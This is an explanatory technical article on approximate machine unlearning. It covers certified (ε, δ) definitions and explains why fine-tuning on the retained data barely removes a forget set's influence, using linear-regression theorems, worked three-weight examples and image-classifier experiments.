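# Fine-tuning and residual information in approximate machine unlearning

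## What does it mean to remove training data from a model?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a model that has already been trained. It is needed when a person withdraws consent to the use of their records, or when an operator discovers mislabelled, pirated or maliciously planted training examples. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their personal data erased. The sure way to honour a request is to discard the model and train a new one without the data. For a large neural network, that can take weeks and cost millions, so researchers look for ways to edit the existing model instead. Most of their methods include further training on the remaining data.

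### How examples leave a trace in the weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets them by gradient descent. It starts with random weights and measures the loss, which is how wrong the network's outputs are on a few examples. It then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats the process with the next few examples, many thousands of times.

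Each training example changes the model's weights, but it isn't stored there as a record that someone could later find and delete. The size and direction of the change depend on the current weights, which in turn depend on all the earlier updates. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the reasons why unlearning is hard, since every update after a network has trained on an example implicitly reflects that example's effect.

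Erasing a person's records from storage therefore leaves the model's weights unchanged unless somebody retrains it. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) makes this point and describes the weights as a compressed representation of the training data. The weights can retain personal details so accurately that researchers have recovered correct addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early language model. *Remember What You Want to Forget*, by Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, recounts that in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had derived from that data.

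### The four objects, and what fine-tuning does

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 10,000 scans, one per patient, and 50 patients withdraw. Their scans are the forget set, and the other 9,950 are the retained set. The original model is the classifier trained on all 10,000 scans. The retrained model is the one the hospital would get by starting over from fresh random weights and training only on the retained set. It is the standard for judging whether unlearning succeeded. It is usually hypothetical, because a hospital that had already trained it would not need a method that takes less computation.

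Fine-tuning means continuing gradient descent from weights that an earlier training run produced, usually for far fewer steps than the first run took. In unlearning, the data for it are normally the retained set. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, write one step of it as

new weights = old weights − γ × (g + λ × old weights),

where g is the gradient on some retained examples, γ is the step size, and λ sets the strength of weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A weight that no example pushes on drifts toward zero.

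Speaking of "the" retrained model is slightly misleading, because there can be more than one. Modern networks are typically overparameterized, meaning they have so many weights that many different settings fit the training data perfectly. Such a fit, with zero error on every training example, is called interpolation. For example, if a model outputs the sum of its two weights, and its only training example has a correct output of 2, then the settings (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (−5, 7) all interpolate, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

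Among the settings that fit the training data exactly, theorists often choose the minimum-norm solution, whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Here that is (1, 1). In linear models this solution is unique and gradient descent from all-zero weights reaches it, so it is a convenient stand-in for the result of retraining. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) uses a closely related method, the hard-margin support vector machine, as a test case. This classical linear classifier uses the shortest weight vector that puts every training example on the correct side of a boundary with a set margin.

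In a real network, the random starting weights and the random order of the examples break the tie. Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that two models with different weights may come from the same dataset, and two models with the same weights may come from different datasets. A definition of unlearning therefore has to compare distributions, meaning the models that a procedure might output and the probability of each. For the same reason, a guarantee describes a procedure and cannot be verified from one finished set of weights. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, cite this ambiguity as a reason to place the guarantee on the training data, which they anonymize in advance, instead of on the weights.

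### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

Exact unlearning is a procedure whose output has the same distribution as retraining on the retained set, so retraining itself trivially qualifies. Approximate unlearning uses less computation, and its output is meant only to be close to that of retraining. Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proof that bounds the distance between its output and a reference that never used the forget set. Certified methods differ from other approximate methods in their evidence for forgetting, although surveys often list the two as rival families. Without a certificate, that evidence comes from tests of the finished model.

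The best-known way to reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. The operator splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each example influences only one model, so only that model has to be retrained after a deletion. Within a shard, the model trains on the data in slices, and the operator saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can restart from the last copy saved before the deleted example was used. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests on the Purchase dataset in less than a quarter of the time of full retraining and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, an image classification task with 1,000 categories, the speed-up was only 1.36-fold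 and top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true category is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy loss to about two points. SISA suits large models poorly because each constituent model sees only a fraction of the data and learns less from it, and the operator has to store the checkpoints and run every constituent for every prediction. It also has to be set up before training begins, so a company cannot apply it to a large network it has already trained.

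### From matching predictions to the (ε, δ) inequality

Cao and Yang named the field in their 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They worried that data derived from raw data can remain after the raw data is deleted. For example, a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for a television quiz show, and news about the show kept arriving on the lab member's phone after he had deleted the search. They measured the completeness of unlearning by the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one give the same prediction. For simple learners, they could reach full completeness with almost no computation. A naive Bayes classifier depends on its training data only through a handful of counts, so subtracting the deleted example from those counts yields exactly the classifier that retraining would.

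Gradient descent has no such fixed counts, because each step depends on the one before. For such learners, Cao and Yang proposed subtracting the deleted example's contribution from the final state and resuming training on the remaining data, which is nearly the same as fine-tuning on the retained set. They argued that this unlearning is complete if the learner can converge to only one state. If it can converge to several, they counted the unlearning as complete provided that the resumed run began from a state the learner might have picked as its starting point anyway. This criterion requires only that retraining *could* have given the result, however improbable. For a neural network, it rules out almost nothing, since random initialization could in principle land on almost any weights, including weights that encode the deleted data.

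*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) closed that gap by defining deletion in terms of probability. Its exact standard requires the model after deletion and the model after retraining to have the same distribution. An appendix sketches a relaxed version, in which the probability that deletion produces any given kind of model is at most a fixed multiple of the probability that retraining does. Because this bound applies in only one direction, retraining could often produce models that deletion never would, and an observer who saw one would know that the deletion procedure had not produced it.

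Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, made the bound two-sided and added a small allowance for failure. The form comes from differential privacy, a standard for confidential databases under which adding or dropping any one record barely changes the probability of any output. For every set S of possible models, (ε, δ)-unlearning requires both

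Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model ∈ S] + δ

and

Pr[reference model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] + δ.

For any property a model might have, such as more than 99% confidence on one of the withdrawn scans, the probability that the unlearned model has it is at most e^ε times the probability that the reference model has it, plus δ. The same bound holds with the two models exchanged. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so if the reference model has a property with probability 20%, the unlearned model has it with probability at most 22.1%, plus δ. At ε = 1, the limit rises to 54.4%, plus δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. The guarantee is weak unless δ is tiny, because δ = 0.01 would allow a procedure that retrains without the withdrawn scans 99 times in 100 and otherwise returns the original model unchanged.

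The guarantee protects privacy by limiting membership inference, which tests whether a given example was in a model's training data, for instance by checking whether the model's error on that example is suspiciously low. If the unlearned model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without the example, the test reveals little, and ε limits how far its result can shift an attacker's odds.

Even if a model's weights are close to those of the retrained model, they can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model, trained with weight decay, in which each training example affects only its own weight. The third weight is non-zero if the third example was in the training data and exactly zero if it was not. A removal procedure that shrinks this weight from about 3 to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but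 anyone who sees the non-zero weight can still tell that the example was used. Closeness protects the example only when random noise masks the remaining difference, so their method randomly perturbs the training loss before any deletion request.

Bourtoule and colleagues do not accept a positive ε as unlearning. They object that a bounded influence is still an influence, and that a person who asks for deletion is owed none. That is a fair reading of the word "unlearning", but it rules out every method except retraining and its relatives. It also treats ε = 0.01 and ε = 10 as the same failure, even though at ε = 0.01 an observer has almost no evidence of whether the data was used.

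Unlearning resembles differential privacy but does not require it. Guo and colleagues note that a differentially private model satisfies their definition of removal with no removal step, since no single example affected it much, but such models usually lose a good deal of accuracy. Ginart and colleagues observe that even an operation that publishes the entire dataset, which is not private at all, can support perfect deletion, because one can publish the dataset again without the deleted record.

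Sekhari and colleagues quantify the difference for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. With n training examples and d weights, their unlearning method can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) examples while the model still performs well on new data. Methods that rely on differential privacy alone can delete about n/d^(1/2). With a million examples and 10,000 weights, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 deletions compared with 10,000.

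Sekhari and colleagues also changed the reference. Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the direct output of the learning algorithm on the retained set. For the two distributions to overlap, the learning algorithm must be noisy, which lowers the accuracy of every model even if no one ever requests a deletion. Sekhari and colleagues instead compare two runs of the unlearning algorithm: one on the original model with the real request, the other on the retrained model with an empty request. Noise can then be added only when a deletion happens. Koloskova and colleagues cover both versions by requiring only that *some* reference procedure without access to the forget set exists, and they mostly use the empty-request form.

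Radić and colleagues point out a loophole in that form. An unlearner that ignores its inputs and always outputs the same distribution of useless models satisfies the inequality perfectly. They therefore add a usefulness condition, which requires that an unlearner given an empty request return, with high probability, a model near the one it received.

### Deleting examples and removing knowledge

The definitions above concern the influence of particular examples, but in work on language models, "unlearning" often means removing a fact, a topic or an ability, regardless of which documents it came from. Koloskova and colleagues call this "concept unlearning" and give the Harry Potter novels and harmful content as examples. They note that its methods often intervene in a model's internal representations without any formal guarantee of removal.

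Retraining is a clear reference for deleting examples. A classifier that never saw 50 particular scans is well defined, even if training it takes a lot of compute. Retraining is a poor reference for removing knowledge, because other documents may contain the same fact. Suppose a developer wants a language model to stop answering questions about Harry Potter and puts the text of the novels in the forget set. Reviews, fan forums and encyclopedia entries stay in the retained set, and a model retrained on them will still name Harry's school. An unlearning procedure with ε = 0 and δ = 0 would reproduce that model, so it would satisfy the formal guarantee perfectly without achieving the developer's goal. A larger forget set helps only up to a point, because nobody can list every document that touches on the novels, and an ability such as writing malicious code may draw on thousands of harmless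 programs.

A model can also meet a developer's goal without meeting the (ε, δ) standard. A language model that declines every question about the novels may satisfy a developer who cares only about what users see. But its weights can still contain the text, and its behavior differs from that of a retrained model, which would answer the questions.

Removing a document's influence and removing a fact are nearly the same thing when only that document contains the fact. If a private phone number occurs in one document, a model that never saw the document can produce the number only by luck, so removing the document's influence also removes the number. But thousands of pages repeat a prime minister's date of birth, so removing the influence of any one of them has almost no effect on whether the model can produce the date.

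## Why does fine-tuning on the retained data alone fail to forget?

Naive fine-tuning trains the original model for a few more passes over the retained set, with no other changes. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as hoping for catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks that learn a new task often lose an old one. That forgetting happens because correcting errors on the new task overwrites the old weights. But the original model has already trained on the retained set and, if it is overparameterized, probably fits that set almost perfectly, so further training has very little to correct.

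### Three models in linear regression

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, made this argument exact for linear regression, in which a model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. They assume that the model has more weights than training examples, and that some setting of the weights, w*, gives every target without error. They then define three models, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector:

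- The original weights w_o have the smallest ‖w‖ of all weights that fit both the retained set and the forget set.
- The fine-tuned weights w_t have the smallest ‖w − w_o‖ of all weights that fit the fine-tuning data, which are some or all of the retained set.
- The retrained weights w_g have the smallest ‖w‖ of all weights that fit the retained set.

The second definition follows from how gradient descent works. In linear regression, the gradient for one example is that example's input scaled in proportion to the error. Training can therefore move the weights only along combinations of the inputs it uses, and if it reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one nearest its starting point. Retraining starts from zero, so it finds the fit with the smallest norm. Fine-tuning starts from w_o, which already fits the retained set, so the nearest fit is w_o itself.

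A linear model with three weights can show why. Suppose the retained set is one example with input (1, 1, 0), the forget set is one example with input (0, 1, 1), and both have the target 2. The shortest weight vector that fits both is (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), which gives 2/3 + 4/3 = 2 on the retained example and 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 on the forget example. The error on the retained example is already 0, so the gradient is 0 and fine-tuning on that example leaves the weights unchanged, whatever the learning rate or number of steps. The error on the forget example therefore also stays at 0. Retraining from zero can move the weights only along (1, 1, 0), and it stops at (1, 1, 0). These weights predict 1 on the forget example, a squared error of 1.

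Subtracting the retrained weights from the original ones gives (−1/3, 1/3, 2/3), which is the forget example's trace in the model. This trace adds −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 to the prediction on the retained example, so training on that example cannot remove it. On the forget example, it adds 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, which is the whole difference between the original prediction of 2 and the retrained prediction of 1.

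Ding and colleagues give the general formula:

w_t = (I − P_t) w_o + P_t w_r

Here w_r is the part of w* that acts on features found in the retained data, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. P_t projects a vector onto the span of the fine-tuning inputs, so it keeps the part that is a sum of multiples of those inputs and discards the rest. Fine-tuning therefore replaces only the part of the original weights that lies in this span. Since the original weights already fit the fine-tuning inputs, the replacement is identical to the part it replaces, and w_t = w_o.

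Retraining keeps the reachable part of the original weights and drops the rest. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove that the shortest weight vector that fits the retained set is the projection of the original weights onto the span of the retained inputs. In the example, projecting (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) onto (1, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 0). A linear model can therefore forget with a single projection, but fine-tuning does not compute it.

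### The two theorems

The first theorem of Ding and colleagues covers distinct features, meaning that the retained set and the forget set have no non-zero features in common. They intend this as an idealized classification task in which each category has its own features. The fine-tuned model has zero error on both sets. The retrained model also has zero error on the retained set, but its weights for the forget set's features stay at zero. It therefore predicts 0 for every forget example, and its error on the forget set is the average squared target.

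Their second theorem allows some features to appear in both the retained set and the forget set, like the middle feature in the three-weight example. The fine-tuned model again has zero error on both sets. The retrained model does better on the forget set than it would without the overlap, because it has learned something about the shared features. In the example, it predicts 1 where the target is 2, for a squared error of 1. If the forget example's input had been (0, 0, 1), with no features in common with the retained one, the retrained model would have predicted 0, for a squared error of 4.

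Overlap changes what the retrained model can do but leaves the fine-tuned model the same. Suppose the forget example were (2, 2, 0) with target 4, which is the retained example doubled. The original and retrained weights would both be (1, 1, 0) and give zero error on the forget example, so there would be nothing to remove. Low error on the forget set therefore indicates a failure to forget only when the retrained model would do worse.

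Ding and colleagues checked the theorems on random synthetic data with 40 features, 30 retained examples and 10 forget examples. They fine-tuned on 1 to 29 of the retained examples, with either zero or eight shared features. Both errors of the fine-tuned model stayed at zero throughout. This confirms the algebra, but the data came from the linear model that the theorems assume, so the result is not evidence about neural networks.

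### What weight decay does to the leftover

Practical training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each fine-tuning step. In the three-weight example, the gradient on the retained data is always a multiple of (1, 1, 0), so it does not affect the leftover, but weight decay does. With decay strength λ and learning rate η, each step multiplies the leftover by (1 − ηλ), so the fraction that remains after k steps is (1 − ηλ)^k. If ηλ = 0.001, half of the leftover remains after about 693 steps and 1% after about 4,600. By then the prediction on the forget example has fallen from 2 to roughly 1.01. The prediction on the retained example stays close to 2 because the gradient pushes it back up whenever decay pulls it below the target.

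In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) find the same factor for another method, unlearning by random labels, in an overparameterized linear classifier. Their formula contains the product of (1 − ηλ) over all steps, which allows the learning rate to vary during the run.

Weight decay does make naive fine-tuning forget, at least in a linear model, but slowly at the settings people use. In their experiments on images, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.01. If the decay strength is 0.0005 and each batch has 128 images, both common choices, ten passes over 50,000 images make about 3,900 steps and shrink the leftover by about 2%. Reducing it to 1% of its original size would take about 2,400 passes at that learning rate, while the original training run took 182, so retraining would take less compute.

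Even the last 1% can matter, for the reason Guo and colleagues gave. After 4,600 steps in the three-weight example, the third weight is about 0.007, whereas retraining from zero would leave it at exactly 0.

### One step from a perfect fit

Naive fine-tuning isn't the only method that depends on gradients of the loss. Block and colleagues consider every update of the form

new weights = original weights − A × (gradient on the retained set) + B × (gradient on the forget set) + noise,

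where the noise averages zero and A and B are positive semidefinite matrices, which can rescale and mix the gradients but never turn them to point the opposite way. With B and the noise set to zero, this is one step of naive fine-tuning. With A set to zero it is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. The form also includes corrections based on influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a model would change without a given example. Some of the earlier certified methods, including those of Guo and colleagues and Sekhari and colleagues, use corrections of this kind.

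Their Theorem 2.1 concerns a model that fits every training example exactly, with a loss that is lowest when the prediction is right. Both gradients are then zero at the original weights, so the update only adds noise to those weights. Methods developed for models with a single best fit, despite the good theory behind them, therefore have no gradient to use when the fit is perfect.

The theorem covers one update, calculated at the original weights. Without noise, repeating the update changes nothing, because the second update starts from the same weights as the first. With noise, the second update starts from a model that no longer fits perfectly, so its gradients needn't be zero. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out forgetting over a long noisy run. It also doesn't cover weight decay, which depends on the weights rather than the loss.

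The result also shows that minimizing the loss on the retained set is not enough for successful unlearning, even though one could argue that training on that set alone could have produced any model that does so. The original model already minimizes this loss, yet its third weight in the example is 2/3. The third feature is zero in the only retained example, so the weight shows that the training data once contained something else.

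Block and colleagues therefore propose a stricter target, the least complex of all the models that minimize the loss on the retained set. They leave open how to measure complexity, which could be the length of the weight vector or the number of neurons the network uses. If only one model has the lowest complexity, the retained set and the chosen measure determine it completely, so it can't carry any information about the forget set. With length as the measure, the target in the example is (1, 1, 0), whose squared length is 2, compared with about 2.67 for the original weights.

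For linear regression, this definition agrees with retraining from zero, so it is hard to fault. For deep networks it is more of a stipulation, because a network trained from random weights needn't end at the simplest perfect fit. A model that reached the target exactly might therefore still behave differently from a retrained one. The target can also be hard to calculate. When simplicity is measured by the number of active neurons in a two-layer network, nobody knows the exact minimum in general, and Block and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of neurons. Their practical algorithm, MinNorm-OG, only approximates the target.

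### Naive fine-tuning on image classifiers

Ding and colleagues also tested naive fine-tuning on ResNet-18, a standard image network, using two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) and CIFAR-100 (100 categories). The forget set was either a random selection of training images or all the images in one category. The table shows the share of forget-set images that each model misclassified.

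| Forget set | Retrained model | Naive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random images, CIFAR-10 | 5.80% | 0.18% |
| Random images, CIFAR-100 | 24.75% | 0.11% |
| One category, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 8.36% |
| One category, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 12.04% |

The failure is clearest when the forget set is a whole category. A model retrained without the category never classifies its images correctly, but the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model still classified almost 92% of the images it was supposed to have forgotten correctly. Fine-tuning took 2.5 minutes, compared with 82 for retraining, and the model kept 99.92% accuracy on the retained set.

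With random images on CIFAR-10, the gap is less than six percentage points, but it matters more than its size suggests. The retrained model's training data excluded the forget images, so it misclassifies about as many of them (5.80%) as it does test images (5.70%). The fine-tuned model misclassifies 5.75% of test images but only 0.18% of forget images, which is close to its error on the retained set. On CIFAR-100 the contrast is larger, at roughly 25% against 0.11%. Membership inference attacks exploit this kind of difference.

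Ding and colleagues ran such an attack and measured the share of forget images it classified as never used in training. For random images on CIFAR-10, the share was 13.91% with the retrained model and 1.70% with the fine-tuned one. The retrained model had seen none of these images, yet the attack still classified 86% of them as training data, so its results mean little except in comparison with retraining. For a whole CIFAR-10 category, the share was 100% with the retrained model and 40.76% with the fine-tuned one.

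The experiments agree with the theorems on the main point but don't match them exactly. If the fine-tuned network were identical to the original, it should still recognize nearly every image in the deleted category, but it failed to recognize 8% to 12% of them. Something in real training causes a little forgetting that the linear model leaves out.

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) also conclude in *Attribute-to-Delete* that once training has minimized a deep network's loss on the forget set, gradient descent on the retained set barely changes its predictions for forget examples. They note that the same procedure does lead to the retrained model when the loss is strongly convex, and so has a single minimum.

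In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned image networks on a retrained model's outputs for the forget set and a sample of the retained set. The networks came close to the retrained model's predictions, including on new images, with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Gradient descent on the retained set alone did far worse. So a network that behaves like the retrained one exists near the original, and ordinary gradient descent can reach it with suitable training targets. The retained set's labels are not suitable, because the original model already matches them. This version is useless as an unlearning method, since it needs a retrained model to supply the outputs, but the result supports the linear account of the failure rather well.

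### Where real training departs from the linear account

Classifiers usually train with logistic or cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the right answers but never reaches zero. The gradient on the retained set therefore becomes very small but doesn't vanish, so the weights keep moving.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate. They proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier (the hard-margin support vector machine), which separates the classes by the widest gap. This limit depends on the training data and not on the starting weights. Fine-tuning such a classifier on the retained set for long enough should therefore bring its boundary close to the one that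 retraining would approach.

Fine-tuning on the retained data alone would take a very long time to forget. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that with a fixed learning rate, the gap to the limit shrinks only as 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion. For linear models with a related loss, much more aggressive learning rates improve the rate to log(t)/√t.

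Without weight decay, the leftover also never goes away. In a linear classifier, the gradient for each example is still a multiple of its input, so training on (1, 1, 0) doesn't change the third weight. The other two weights grow without limit, so the third has less and less effect on which class the model chooses. The model would eventually classify like a retrained one, but its weights would still contain the leftover.

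Deep networks are less predictable. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys a similar result for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Once the loss is low enough, idealized training converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, whatever the starting weights. But a network can have many such points, and the starting weights may influence which one training approaches. The survey cautions that results about the limit may not be enough to explain what happens in practice.

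Random noise in training can also move the weights. Networks train on small random batches, so each step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient. This noise has an effect only if the fit is imperfect or some labels change at random, because at a perfect fit the gradient is zero for every example. *Flatter, faster* (2022) describes the perfect fits of an overparameterized network as a connected surface. Plain gradient descent does not move the weights along this surface, but noise does, often toward regions where the loss curves less. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) derives equations for this drift when the learning rate is very small.

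Many models that fit the retained data perfectly get the forget examples wrong, and the weights can drift toward these models during naive fine-tuning. But the drift follows the shape of the loss on the retained data, and the forget set doesn't affect its direction. An operator couldn't tell from the retained data when the weights had drifted far enough.

There is evidence that noise causes forgetting during ordinary training. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, measured how well privacy attacks work on examples that a model hasn't seen for a while. Standard image, speech and language models became less vulnerable over time. Models trained deterministically did not, so they suggest randomness as the explanation. They also show that in the worst case a model can memorize an example forever. The results are perhaps only slightly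 encouraging for naive fine-tuning, because a finished model that fits its training data has far fewer errors left to correct than a model in the middle of a large training run.

Block and colleagues tested plain, noisy and weight-decayed fine-tuning. In one experiment, they trained a small network on a sine curve and a forget set of poisoned points, all with the value 1.5. They measured error as the largest distance between the network's output and the true curve. After 10 passes, the median error was 3.38 for plain fine-tuning, 3.63 with added noise and 3.38 with weight decay. After 1,000 passes, it had fallen to 1.58, 1.35 and 1.29, still above the 0.84 that MinNorm-OG reached. Block and colleagues find that all three kinds of fine-tuning have difficulty moving away from the original model, which fits the poisoned points.

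Another experiment used colored images of the digits 0 and 1. In the retained set, color alone identified the digit. The forget set contained images with the colors swapped, so the original model had learned to classify by shape. A retrained model would use color, which is easier to learn. Block and colleagues scored each unlearned model by how often its answer matched the color. With a tenth of the retained data and 10 passes, plain fine-tuning scored 0.73, fine-tuning with weight decay scored 0.92, and fine-tuning with noise scored 0.50, no better than guessing. These results fit the linear account, in which decay acts on the leftover and the retained gradient doesn't. They also suggest that noise alone doesn't reliably help over a short run.

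Nonlinear models bring a further difficulty, since their loss can have several separate local minima. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), a study of methods that raise the loss on the forget set, gives a toy example in which models get trapped in a poor local minimum and fine-tuning cannot get them out.

### Can overparameterization help?

Some experiments suggest that spare capacity may not be the reason fine-tuning fails to forget, even though it allows a model to fit the retained set while keeping its fit to the forget set. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, trained image classifiers of many different widths and applied five unlearning methods to each, in more than 64,000 runs. They counted a network as overparameterized if it misclassified less than 0.1% of its training images, and as underparameterized if it misclassified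 more than 10%. They evaluated unlearning for privacy, where a membership attack should do no better than chance, and for bias removal, where the model should stop giving the labels it had learned from the forget set.

Overparameterized networks usually did better on both goals, with a reasonable loss of test accuracy. Alon and Dar explain this by examining which inputs the networks classified differently after unlearning. Wide networks could change their predictions near the forget examples without changing them elsewhere, which was harder for narrow networks.

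This doesn't contradict Ding and colleagues, because naive fine-tuning wasn't among the five methods. Four of them train on the forget set, for example by giving its images random labels, so their updates don't depend on errors on the retained set. The fifth uses only retained data, plus a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. It failed to remove bias, and Alon and Dar note that the failure can matter more in overparameterized networks, which memorize the biasing examples. Spare capacity seems to help when a method has some signal about what to change, but it lets the old fit persist when the method uses only the retained set. The bias goal also calls for caution, because it rewards as many errors on the forget set as possible, while a retrained model would often get many of those images right.

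Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They count an unlearning update as successful only if it drives the weights away from the original minimum rather than letting them settle back into it. Their update lowers the loss on the retained set while raising it on the forget set. If the two sets shape the loss in similar ways, these effects largely cancel and the weights stay near the original minimum. For a two-layer network trained on a mixture of signal and noise, they prove that noisier data makes forgetting easier, because the network has to memorize noisier examples individually and those examples shape the loss in less similar ways.

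Their result depends on the half of the update that uses the forget set. Without that half, the update is ordinary training on the retained set. At a small enough learning rate, this training is stable around the original minimum, which by their criterion means that unlearning has failed.

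## What does fine-tuning do after a removal step?

Fine-tuning on the retained set changes little in a model that already fits that set, so most practical methods begin with a removal step. This step changes the weights to destroy the forget set's influence, and it usually destroys some useful knowledge too. Repair fine-tuning, which is training on the retained set during or after the removal step, restores the lost accuracy.

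The damage depends on the removal step. Masking sets selected weights to zero, and resetting replaces them with new random values. Both discard what those weights contributed to predictions on the retained set.

Gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. In linear regression, Dolgova and Stich show that every step multiplies the error on the forget example by the same factor, which is greater than 1. If the factor is 1.2, an error of 0.01 grows to about 2.4 in 30 steps, and nothing in the procedure stops it there. In Block and colleagues' sine-curve experiment, where the true curve stays between −1 and 1, gradient ascent gave a median error of 3.56 after 10 passes, 27.7 after 100 and about 1,700 after 1,000.

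Unlearning by random labels trains the model to give arbitrary answers for the forget examples. The model can do no worse than guess on these examples, but it also gets worse on retained examples that resemble them. Weight negation multiplies every weight in a chosen layer by −1. The later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training, and the loss generally rises on all the data.

### Erasing and repairing in the 2023 competition

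The combination of removal and repair was already common in 2023, when NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, hosted its first competition on unlearning. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,121 teams took part. The teams had to write code to remove the influence of about 2% of the training images from a ResNet-18 that estimated people's ages from photographs. The code could take at most about a fifth as long as retraining. The score multiplied an estimate of forgetting by the model's accuracy relative to a retrained model, so a method that forgot well but made the model less accurate would lose points.

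Most of the entries had an "erase" phase and a "repair" phase. To erase, some teams reset a few layers, which they chose by rules of thumb, at random, or by the size of the weights or gradients. Others added random noise to the weights, and one team pushed the model's predictions on the forget images toward equal probabilities for every age group. To repair the model, most teams trained it on the retained images and their labels. Some also trained it to match the original model's predictions on retained images, which could bring back a little of the forget set's influence.

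The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the weights but lost the most points for accuracy. Naive fine-tuning, which the organizers supplied as a baseline, had the lowest forgetting score among the methods they compared. It classified 93.6% of the forget images correctly, compared with 85.6% for retraining.

Several leading entries beat the published methods of the time, but the teams had developed their code to maximize this score. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) later compared 18 methods, seven of them from the competition, on five image datasets and two kinds of network. The competition's best method was less reliable in these settings. Two other entries, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, did consistently well, while gradient ascent did consistently badly.

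Cadet and colleagues also found that naive fine-tuning was a reliable baseline with the right settings, which is hard to reconcile with the linear theory. This is probably because they searched 300 combinations of settings for each method. A high enough learning rate can disrupt a model's near-perfect fit, so fine-tuning first damages the model and then repairs it. An experiment by Dolgova and Stich is consistent with this explanation. Naive fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the retained set to 94.1%, compared with 99.9% for retraining, and the model forgot a little.

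### What repair leaves in a linear model

In linear regression, it is possible to work out exactly what repair achieves. Because training moves the weights only along the retained inputs, a repair that reaches a perfect fit gives

repaired weights = retrained weights + leftover,

where the leftover is the part of the damaged weights that is perpendicular to every retained input. Repair therefore leads to the retrained model only if the removal step has already eliminated this part. Setting every weight to zero would eliminate it, but then the "repair" would be retraining.

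The three-weight example shows how a more selective removal step can be insufficient. The retained input is (1, 1, 0), the forget input is (0, 1, 1), and both have the target 2. The table lists the results after each removal step and repair. All the repaired models predict exactly 2 on the retained example.

| Removal step | Weights after removal | Weights after repair | Prediction on the forget example |
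|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) | 2 |
| Zero the third weight | (2/3, 4/3, 0) | (2/3, 4/3, 0) | 4/3 |
| Zero the last two weights | (2/3, 0, 0) | (4/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/3 |
| Negate all three weights | (−2/3, −4/3, −2/3) | (4/3, 2/3, −2/3) | 0 |
| Zero all three (retraining) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

Zeroing the third weight, which only the forget example uses, leaves the prediction on the retained example at 2, so fine-tuning has nothing to repair. But the forget example also affected the middle weight, which both examples use. That weight is still 4/3, whereas retraining would make it 1. As a result, the squared error on the forget example is only 4/9, compared with 1 for retraining.

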